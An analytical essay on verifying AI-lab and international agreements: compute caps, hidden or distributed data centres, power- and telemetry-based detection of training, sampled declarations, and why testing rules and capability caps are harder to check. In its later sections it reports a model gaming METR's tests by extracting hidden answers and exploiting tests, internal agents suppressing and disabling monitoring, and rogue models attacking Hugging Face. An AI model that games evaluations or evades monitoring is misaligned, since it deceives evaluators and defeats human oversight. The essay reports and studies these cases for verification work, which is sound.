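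A site at the threshold can also do more computing as chips improve, because the amount of visible equipment depends on the heat the site produces. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* estimates that 16 MW of IT power supports about 20,000 H100-equivalents, or 12,500 for every 10 MW. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents and could do 10^26 FLOP in under five months. An agreement that relied on finding every 10 MW site would gradually become easier to evade, even if the satellites worked just as well.

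### Deliberate concealment

Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they find that observers can't rule out an actively concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would do 10^26 FLOP in 33 days. If rivals took two months to confirm that a suspicious building was a data centre, a training run of that size would already be over.

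The chips for such a site might well be available. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips remain unaccounted for after tracing, so the largest hidden cluster could contain roughly that many at most. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar figure for smuggling into China, with a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents.

Electricity records could expose a data centre that looks like an ordinary building from above. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously, and so do cryptocurrency mines. The United States has at least 137 of these mines, some drawing up to 500 MW. A steady 10 MW load would justify a closer look but wouldn't show that anyone was training an AI model. Combining electricity records with overhead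 images would rule out many candidates.

The owner could avoid the electricity records by generating power on site, but this may leave other evidence. In the United States, gas turbines need an air-quality permit, and Epoch AI could see the turbines at Abilene in a satellite image.

Putting a data centre underground or underwater would hide the building. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), satellites would probably struggle to find such sites if their owners also kept strong secrecy. The paper suggests asking suppliers about their customers, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. Seismic and acoustic sensors could also pick up the vibration of cooling machinery underground. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that these sensors have to be close to the site, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country, and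 the owner could dampen the vibration.

A known data centre could also contain a hidden room for undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes checking for such rooms, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the design information of nuclear facilities. The IAEA also uses satellite images to assess states' declarations and plan inspections, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) explains. Analysts who have declarations to compare with the images can look for discrepancies at particular sites instead of judging every large building in a country.

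### Training across many small sites

A lab could also split training across small, connected sites. Each site would train its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites would exchange updates to keep the copies synchronised.

Splitting a training run across sites used to be impractical because the updates they exchange are so large. For a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, a full update is 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of 25 gigabits per second takes 64 seconds, which is far too long if the sites have to send one after every training step. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method that cuts the bandwidth needed for distributed training by a factor of about 100. In this example, that would reduce the average delay to less than a second per step.

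Ten sites with 5,000 H100s each would all be below Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold. Together, at 35% utilisation, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 66 days. Co-ordinating the sites would probably lower utilisation, but even at half the speed the run would take about four and a half months.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates halting the development of superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty that would make each of those sites illegal unless registered, because it requires registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips in different places count as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they work together on the same task. The treaty would therefore forbid secret distributed training, but an evader could keep each site just under the limit and, if inspectors found one, deny that it was connected to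 any others.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Nvidia's older A100, for example, can have the same 80 gigabytes as an H100 but is about a third as fast. An evader could run 50 A100s at each site under the computing limit but only 16 under the memory limit, and so would need about three times as many sites. MIRI calculates that adding the memory limit would multiply the number of sites needed for a frontier-scale run by five and nearly double the cost. These figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger runs than anyone has tried.

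The memory rule would make it illegal to run the ten-site network without registering it, and inspectors who found one unregistered site wouldn't have to prove what it was computing. The rule wouldn't help them find that site, though, and if the site was below both limits, they would still need evidence connecting it to others. For this, MIRI relies on tracking existing chips, protecting whistleblowers and inspecting suspicious sites. It expects a network under the rule to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and considers it highly unlikely that all of them would stay secret.

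Competing labs could adopt a version of this rule by promising to declare every cluster they use above 16 H100-equivalents, including rented ones. If a lab then used an undeclared site with 5,000 H100s, the omission would itself be a breach.

### A company and a state

Most of this research considers a government that hides a national programme. A state can close its airspace to surveillance aircraft but not to satellites. It can also keep permits secret and stop its utilities from sharing data.

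Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, imagines the United States and China agreeing to regulate AI together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% that a state might hide. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more detailed estimate that China could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement. Epoch AI's count for the end of 2025 is 20.2 million H100-equivalents, so those percentages would be about 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a hidden site to complete a large training run within months.

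A US company has much less control over its surroundings. It needs permits from local authorities and usually a grid connection from a utility, and its builders and staff may talk. If the government wanted to help enforce an agreement between labs, it could get electricity records from utilities and send inspectors to suspicious buildings. Without the government's help, rival labs can buy satellite images and read public permits, but they can't demand a utility's records or enter the building. They may learn even less about foreign sites, because countries differ widely in how they publish permits.

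For these reasons, a company would probably gain little from building a secret data centre. It could instead rent part of a large, known one, since Epoch AI sometimes can't establish who uses the chips in such data centres or how many each user has.

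## Checking what known chips are being used for

A lab that secretly moves 50,000 of its million chips from serving customers to training, as in the earlier example, doesn't have to hide any chips. To catch it, a verifier would have to find out what the chips were computing. The verifier could look for physical signs of training, such as a pattern in the chips' power use, or have the lab declare everything its chips compute and test whether the declarations are true.

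### How training differs from inference

For inference, chips pass an input through the model and return the output. In training, they start with the same step (the forward pass), then work out how each parameter should change (the backward pass) and apply the changes (the optimiser update). The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). During the update, the chips mostly move numbers in and out of memory, so their power draw dips briefly. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found this dip to be the most recognisable sign of training.

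Training also takes more memory. Common training methods store several extra numbers for each parameter, which can increase the memory needed for the earlier 100-billion-parameter model from 200 gigabytes to about 1.6 terabytes. But chips that serve many customers at once also fill their memory with the conversations in progress, so full memory is weak evidence of training.

Training and inference differ more in their network traffic. In a large training run, groups of chips within a single site exchange updates at every step. Inference chips, which serve customers, may exchange a lot of data with the few others that hold parts of the same model, but they don't have to keep in step with the whole cluster. Because thousands of training chips compute together and then wait for the exchange, the cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) describe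 in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Inference has no such regular rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

Reinforcement learning blurs these differences because the model spends much of the run attempting tasks, which is inference. If attempts took 80% of a 5 × 10^25 FLOP run, only 10^25 FLOP would look like training, and the lab could run the attempts on separate chips that never do a backward pass. Those chips would still have to receive each new version of the model, and their outputs would go back to the lab instead of to customers, so network records would probably be better evidence than power readings. Nobody seems to have tested this. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Rahman and Tajdari do not include reinforcement learning in their list of kinds of training.

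### Recognising training from physical signs

Nvidia's chips already report their power use, temperature, memory use and similar readings. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and built a classifier that distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They then tested it on 20 families of methods for disguising training, each time using a family left out of its training data. The classifier caught at least 90% of the training in 15 of the families, but its accuracy on the hardest cases was between 43% and 87%.

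The classifier also misclassified about 3% of other work as training. At that rate it would flag about 30,000 chips in a fleet of a million that was doing no training, nearly as many as the 37,000 that a lab would need to exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A verifier would have to check whether the classifier kept flagging the same chips.

Whoever controls a machine's software can forge the readings. This is less of a problem for labs that rent, because the cloud company can collect the readings itself. SpaceX, for instance, could in principle do so for the chips it leases to Anthropic. Google and Meta own most of their machines, so a verifier could trust their readings only if the chips had a tamper-proof way of reporting them. That doesn't exist yet, according to the same three researchers, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

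An external sensor avoids the problem. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. They used these recordings to distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. The best disguise they tried for training was to mix ordinary inference with occasional updates to only a few parameters. A detector not trained on this disguise caught it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time once they added a rule for the dip during the update. Their four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a lab that used them would need more chips or more time.

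A meter on the whole building would be easier to install than a sensor on every chip. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a program that followed the once-a-second rhythm detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight disguises defeated the program at this timescale. Varying the amount of work in each step enough to break up the rhythm hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the program still caught at least 87% of the runs over a whole day. In small experiments, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to train the model equally well.

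These results come from a mathematical model of a data centre, and nobody has repeated them on a real one. Training in the simulations used at least 20% of the AI load, whereas training on 50,000 of a site's 500,000 chips would use about 10%. Large batteries could also smooth out the rhythm completely, and an honest operator might install them to protect the grid.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's current during permitted work and had a program flag anything that looked different, rather than teaching the program to recognise training. The program found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Because it needed no examples of cheating, a lab couldn't evade it just by disguising training in a new way.

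The recordings of permitted work are the weak point, because the lab runs the chips while the verifier makes the recordings. Kimpson found that adding about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the program miss one kind of hidden training completely. The program raised no extra false alarms that might have warned the verifier, and it still flagged more than 99% of open training, so testing it with an open training run wouldn't have revealed the problem either. The verifier therefore has to make sure that only permitted work is running during the recordings. The test used only one chip and a model of 168 million parameters. A lab that serves many models would need recordings of every kind of work it declares.

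A perfect detector of training would reveal any breach of a pause on all training. If an agreement instead allows runs below 10^26 FLOP, someone would also have to add up each run's calculations, because a forbidden run otherwise looks much like a permitted one.

### Declaring work and rerunning a sample

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is the usual starting point for checking declarations. It proposes that software built into each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in the chip's memory. The lab would keep records of its training runs, and an inspector who retrieved a snapshot could ask the lab to prove how it had produced that model.

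In a proof of learning, the lab saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data it used in between. The verifier takes one copy, repeats the training on the same data and checks that the result matches the next copy. Repeating a few intervals out of thousands takes little compute compared with the original run. A lab that claimed 8 × 10^25 FLOP for a model trained with 1.3 × 10^26 would have to produce fake training records that passed these checks.

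Combined with later proposals, the whole check would go roughly like this:

1. The lab makes a record of every job, with the model, code and data it used, the chips and the times.
2. It sends the verifier a hash of each record, a short code computed from the contents. Any change to the record would change the hash, so the lab can keep the record private but can't rewrite it later.
3. The verifier then chooses some of the records at random.
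4. The lab sends those records to a computing cluster that both sides trust. The cluster reruns part of each job and reports whether the results match.
5. The verifier compares the declared total with independent measurements of the chips, such as their power use.

If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

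If 2% of the records are false and the verifier checks 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. With 200 checks it is about 98%. For the same share of false records, a million records take about as many checks as ten thousand. But if only 0.1% are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance.

The formula holds only if a rerun always exposes a false record. If half of the false records pass, 100 checks find one only 63% of the time. The chance also depends on how much computing each record covers. A secret run declared as one harmless job among 10,000 would make up 0.01% of the records, and 100 checks would find it about 1% of the time. If each record instead covered one chip for one day, a secret run on 50,000 of a million chips would make up 5% of the records, and 100 checks would find it over 99% of the time.

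### How the checks could work in practice

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates the question of whether a party's declared work follows the rules from the question of whether it does any undeclared work. It proposes six layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps that copy the data passing between chips, and reruns combined with physical sensors. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers are largely independent, so a lab that forged its chips' records might still have to explain the data on its network. But labs will probably be able to evade the technical layers until researchers solve several open problems, including how to spot code designed to fool a partial rerun.

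Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the network instead of just observing it. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second and sends each token in a 200-byte message, the group needs about 51 megabytes a second to serve customers. At that speed, sending a 200-gigabyte training update would take about 65 minutes, which is far too long to do at every training step.

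Better training methods weaken this limit. The Google DeepMind method mentioned earlier, which cuts traffic by a factor of about 100, would reduce the 65 minutes to 39 seconds. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning would also fit through the slow connection, because they are mostly text. The limit therefore seems more useful for stopping the first, largest stage of training than later improvements to a model.

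*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster. A device on each outside connection would compute hashes of the traffic and send only these to the verifier. The lab would store the traffic, and the verifier could later pick hashes and have a secure facility rerun the corresponding computations. The device would also even out the timing of messages and overwrite unused parts of them, so that the lab couldn't use either to smuggle out data. Optical splitters, which passively divide the light in a fibre, would let each side check the device without interfering with it.

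A lab could still train a forbidden model inside the cluster, but would have trouble using it. Copying the model out would create traffic that didn't belong to any declared job. If the lab left the model inside and used it to answer questions, the answers wouldn't match those from a rerun of the declared model.

Reruns rarely match exactly, however, because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time. The verifier has to tolerate small differences, and the lab could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the lab could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each writing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes the outputs exactly repeatable would prevent this, and DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, has published such software for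 one of its large models.

| Proposal | What the parties must trust | What stays confidential | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | The chips' built-in software and the tracking of chip sales | Models, data and training settings | A design that needs a new form of proof of learning |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Secure chips, or external devices that both sides have inspected | Models, data and code | Some security features in current chips; many other parts are unbuilt |
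| Scher and Thiergart | For reruns, a shared cluster; for network limits, physical checks of the wiring | Code, if the verifier relies on network limits | Network parts that need minor changes; most other methods need years of research |
| Cankaya and colleagues | Physical control of the site and a secure facility for reruns | Everything except the hashes | A slow software simulation; no working device |

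Scher and Thiergart call a cluster that both sides trust "a tall order" for rival governments. Two American companies would probably find it easier, since they could hire the same auditor and sue if it leaked their secrets. They would still have to hand over their most valuable code and data, though only to a machine.

### Why the declarations must be complete

If a lab submits 10,000 true records but leaves out its forbidden run, the verifier could check every record and find nothing wrong. Sampling covers only what the lab has declared, so the verifier also needs evidence that nothing is missing.

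Scher and Thiergart propose a register of chip-hours, in which a secret run on 50,000 of a million chips would leave 5% of the time unexplained. A careful cheater would hide this gap by falsely declaring that chips were broken, or that serving customers took 600,000 chips when it took 550,000. Rerunning the declared work could expose this by showing how much chip time it should have taken. But honest labs also waste chip time, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating a job's best possible efficiency as an unsolved problem.

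Power use would seem to offer an independent total, since every operation takes energy. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies. Less precise numbers take less energy to multiply, and multiplying zeros takes less than multiplying other values. A lab could do its declared work cheaply, claim that it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculate the most that a lab could hide in this way. As a share of the machine's capacity, it is the smaller of

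h × (e_high − e_low) / e_hidden + b  and  (1 − h) × s

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, e_high and e_low are the most and least energy that work could use per operation, and e_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The term b allows for uncertainty about the power the machine uses when idle, and s is how much faster the hidden work can run because it uses less precise numbers. The first expression is the amount of hidden work that the unexplained energy could power, and the second is the amount that would fit into the remaining time.

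On Nvidia A100 chips, declared operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and hidden ones used as little as 0.51. The value of b was about 0.26, and s was 2. If the declared work uses 42% of capacity, both expressions come to about 1.16, so power readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do at its declared precision. This is an upper bound, and a real lab might not be able to combine all these savings, but Kimpson and colleagues built a schedule that hid at least 41%.

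Rerunning the declared work and further restricting the operator bring the bound down to 5.9%. That would be a great improvement for a small cluster, but for a million H100s over 90 days, 5.9% would be about 4.6 × 10^26 operations, more than four times the cap in the example. The verifier would have to get the bound down to about 1.3% to rule out a run of 10^26 operations.

The verifier could also sample the chips instead of the lab's list. Shavit's snapshots would allow this because they would record whatever was in the chips' memory. The verifier would pick chips and times at random and ask the lab which declared job explained each snapshot. If 5% of the chips were working on a secret run, 100 snapshots would almost certainly include one that the lab couldn't explain. To hide the run, the lab would have to forge that snapshot or stop the chip from saving it, so the method depends on chip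 software that the lab can't alter.

For labs that rent chips, the cloud company can supply the missing total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes adding up each customer's compute from allocation logs, billing records and usage data. The paper is about enforcing export controls, but the same records would show whether a lab had left 50,000 chips out of its declarations. Cloud companies would have to share their figures, because a lab could spread its work over several of them. Google and Meta run most of their chips themselves, so no outside company has a full set of logs to compare with their declarations. A verifier would need sensors, network taps or inspectors at their sites.

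## Why safety procedures and capability limits are harder to check than compute

Even if sensors, network taps and reruns let a verifier count every FLOP at all of a lab's sites, the verifier wouldn't know whether the lab had tested its newest model for dangerous capabilities before letting its own researchers use it.

An agreement might set a compute cap of 10^26 FLOP per training run and a process standard requiring labs to test every model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before anyone in the company uses it for work. Both rules are simple to state, but the process standard is much harder to check.

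### A limit on FLOP and a duty to test

Nobody could tell from a lab's power use or chip-hours if it had skipped its tests, because testing takes so little compute. A lab that breaks the cap in 90 days has to keep about 37,000 H100s busy. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A set of 1,000 test tasks at a million tokens each would take 2 × 10^20 FLOP, one 500,000th of the cap. A hundred H100s could finish it in about an hour and a half at 35% utilisation.

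The evidence that a lab has tested its models is a document the lab writes itself. Rivals can compare what a lab says about its chips with suppliers' accounts, permits and satellite images, but they usually have nothing to compare with a test report. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. These are allegations, and the two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident. The state learned the larger number through an investigation with subpoena powers, which rival labs don't have.

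The testing rule also needs most of its terms defined. It has to specify whether each of the many intermediate copies a lab saves during training needs testing, whether a slightly fine-tuned version needs new tests, and whether a researcher who tries the model for an afternoon is using it for work. Otherwise, a lab could settle these questions in its own favour without lying. FLOP totals have ambiguities too, such as numerical precision, but the parties can settle most of them with a formula.

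Even with good definitions, a lab can do a test badly. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A tester who lets it try once has a 5% chance of seeing it succeed, while one who lets it try 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.95^50). Both can truthfully report that they tested the model. An agreement can easily specify the number of attempts, but it's harder to specify how much effort testers must put into writing good prompts or giving the model useful tools.

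Finally, outsiders can't see a model that a lab uses only internally, because it has no customers, price or public documentation. Sometimes even the lab knows too little about what its models are doing to report on them accurately. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

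### Measuring a capability

A capability cap falls between a compute cap and a safety procedure. Like a compute cap, it sets a numerical limit, and an outsider who has the model can repeat the test without relying on the lab's records. But the model's score depends on how the testers run and score the test.

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

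The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it submitted work containing exploits that revealed hidden tests. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
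|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If the labs had agreed to a cap of 50 hours, OpenAI could have cited the first row to show that it had complied, and a rival could have cited either of the other rows to accuse it of a breach. They could have disagreed in this way even if both were looking at the same recordings of the same attempts.

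There is a reasonable case for each method. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its programming skill. But if the parties wrote the cap because they feared hacking, a successful exploit is what they wanted to measure, and counting it as a failure would make a dangerous model look safe. Discarding the attempts avoids the choice, but it left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

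METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so even an outside evaluator relied on the lab for some of its evidence.

Agreeing on the scoring method in advance would remove one source of dispute, but the parties would also have to agree on the prompts and instructions, because METR believes these affect how often a model cheats. A better score could also be misleading. METR warns that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of bad behaviour, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. If a model cheated unnoticed, METR would count the stolen answers as real successes and so measure a longer time horizon.

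### Did labs keep their earlier promises?

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models, protect them from theft and report on their risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. The average was 53%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

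Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things, across all the risks the commitments listed. This point comes closest to the testing rule above.

These scores mostly measure disclosure. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. A company could have kept a promise and scored zero because it published nothing, or scored a point for describing a practice its staff ignored. The commitments didn't require companies to publish most of this information, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Scores for protecting model weights (the files that hold a model's parameters) were especially low, with 11 companies at zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits its other results. The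 other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so together they could have scored no more than 10 of the 48 possible points, or 21%.

Some points were also too easy to get. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that generate either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

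The scorers often disagreed. Two of them judged every case separately and reached the same answer in 76%, before the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Since companies passed about half of the indicators, random guessing at that rate would have produced agreement about 50% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. The scope of the promises also changed. The July 2023 version covered models more powerful than the industry's frontier, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under the July wording, a lab that trailed its competitors could release its strongest model yet without any obligations.

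Wang and colleagues summarise an earlier review in which MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done. Six replied. The magazine found signs of progress on red-teaming and labelling, and less on sharing information and reporting to the public. It relied on brief answers from the companies, so it couldn't establish whether they had behaved as well as they claimed either.

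### Disputes under California's SB 53

Some of these promises have had legal force since January 2026. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

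The first public dispute over California's new AI safety law concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that a High rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it said this one couldn't (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

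The dispute was partly about what the rule meant and partly about measurement. OpenAI had no definitive test of whether a model could work independently for long periods, so it used substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for working independently. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the original text was clear. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

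OpenAI's caution may have made it more open to the accusation. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* explains that the company treated the model as High without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. If OpenAI had waited for such evidence, the disputed safeguards might never have come up. When a lab rates its own model and a higher rating adds duties, the lab has a reason to choose the lower rating.

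After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, informed people couldn't agree whether the company's rule on halting development applied, even though the public knew far more about the models' behaviour than it normally would. OpenAI's framework says the company will "halt further development" of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified strong enough safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, thought that a plain reading put the models over the threshold, but conceded that the flaws they used might not have been severe enough. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that OpenAI didn't directly answer questions about whether the models had reached the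 Critical level.

California sued OpenAI in November under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports the attorney general's claim that the full extent of the problem is still unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered his detailed questions. OpenAI says it has published technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified.

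### When a lab changes its own rule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A rewritten version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

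Anthropic made the change openly, so it was not a secret defection, but it makes compliance harder to judge. Training a model without adequate safeguards would have broken the policy in January but could have been permissible in March if a rival was close behind. An outsider would need to know which version of the policy applied when Anthropic made the decision and how far ahead Anthropic was. Even Anthropic can't be sure of its lead, because its rivals' best models may be unreleased.

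SB 53 doesn't prevent such changes. As Johnston summarises it, the law requires a lab to adopt a safety plan of its choice, which it can change as needed, and not to violate the plan or lie about it. A lab could therefore improve its compliance record by weakening its plan. Competing labs could write a stricter agreement, in which each lab files a fixed version of its rules and can change them only after, say, 60 days' notice. The others would then have time to object or change their own plans.

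### Why an easily checked cap may miss the danger

All this seems to favour compute caps, but labs would agree to a cap because they were worried about what a model could do, and training compute is only indirect evidence of that. MIRI's *Summary* of the work by Scher and Thiergart calls it a "useful, though imperfect, proxy for capabilities", and several things can make it less reliable.

Training methods improve, so a lab can get the same capability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. After three years, a lab under a 10^26 FLOP cap could train a model that would have taken 8 × 10^26 FLOP when the parties signed the agreement. To keep the same limit on capability, they would have to lower the cap to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. A lab could exceed that in 90 days with about 4,600 H100s, fewer than the 10,000 or so that observers can reliably find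 at a single site. So the parties would have to either keep a cap that limited capability less each year or adopt one that was much harder to check.

A lab can also get around a compute cap through distillation, in which it trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model acquires much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. A lab that had a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP before the agreement could distil it into a series of new models at 2 × 10^25 FLOP each, and every run would comply. The parties could count the larger model's compute towards each smaller one, but then verifiers would need to know where the training data came from.

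Further training after the main run raises a similar problem. The compute a lab uses for later fine-tuning and modifications counts towards SB 53's threshold, so the earlier example of 8 × 10^25 FLOP plus 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would exceed it. Counting this compute closes an obvious loophole, but equal amounts of compute don't necessarily add equal danger. A short, specialised run could greatly improve a model's hacking skills while barely changing the total. Better tools or more time to work on each problem could make a model more capable without any training.

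*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that even if verifiers can prove that a lab used fewer than a certain number of FLOP, or that a model scored below a certain level on a test, someone still has to show that the limit addresses the risk. A compute cap does at least restrict labs by ruling out very large runs. It could also be used mainly to decide which models need testing, much as SB 53 uses its threshold, though distilled models below the threshold would still go untested.

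### Making procedures easier to check

Labs could make the testing rule easier to verify by keeping records that they can't rewrite. Before testing a model, a lab would send a verifier a hash of the test plan and of the model's weights. It would send a hash of the results before giving staff access to the model. If a dispute arose, the lab would show the verifier the files, and the verifier could confirm that they matched the hashes and that the tests were done before staff got access. This would expose a lab that invented its results after an accident, though it wouldn't show that the tests were any good.

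The records also need protection from the models. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A log of who used a model, and when, would be better evidence if the lab sent each entry straight to an outside system that its agents couldn't reach.

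Outsiders could also run agreed tests. MIRI suggests doing this in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove what code it is running. Both sides would approve the test code beforehand, and the system would check that the tested weights matched those the lab had trained or was using. This could catch a lab that submitted a weaker model. MIRI expects simple versions soon, but doubts that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined government. Companies in the same country may need less protection, since MIRI considers them generally less adversarial than rival states and less willing to break laws. A secure environment wouldn't determine what to test for, though, and MIRI says AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

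Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state its goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company had met it. For the testing rule, this might mean listing the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model gets and how cheating is treated. But the more precisely the parties define the tests, the easier it is for a lab to train its model to do well on them without making it safer. Keeping some tasks secret until the day of the test would help.

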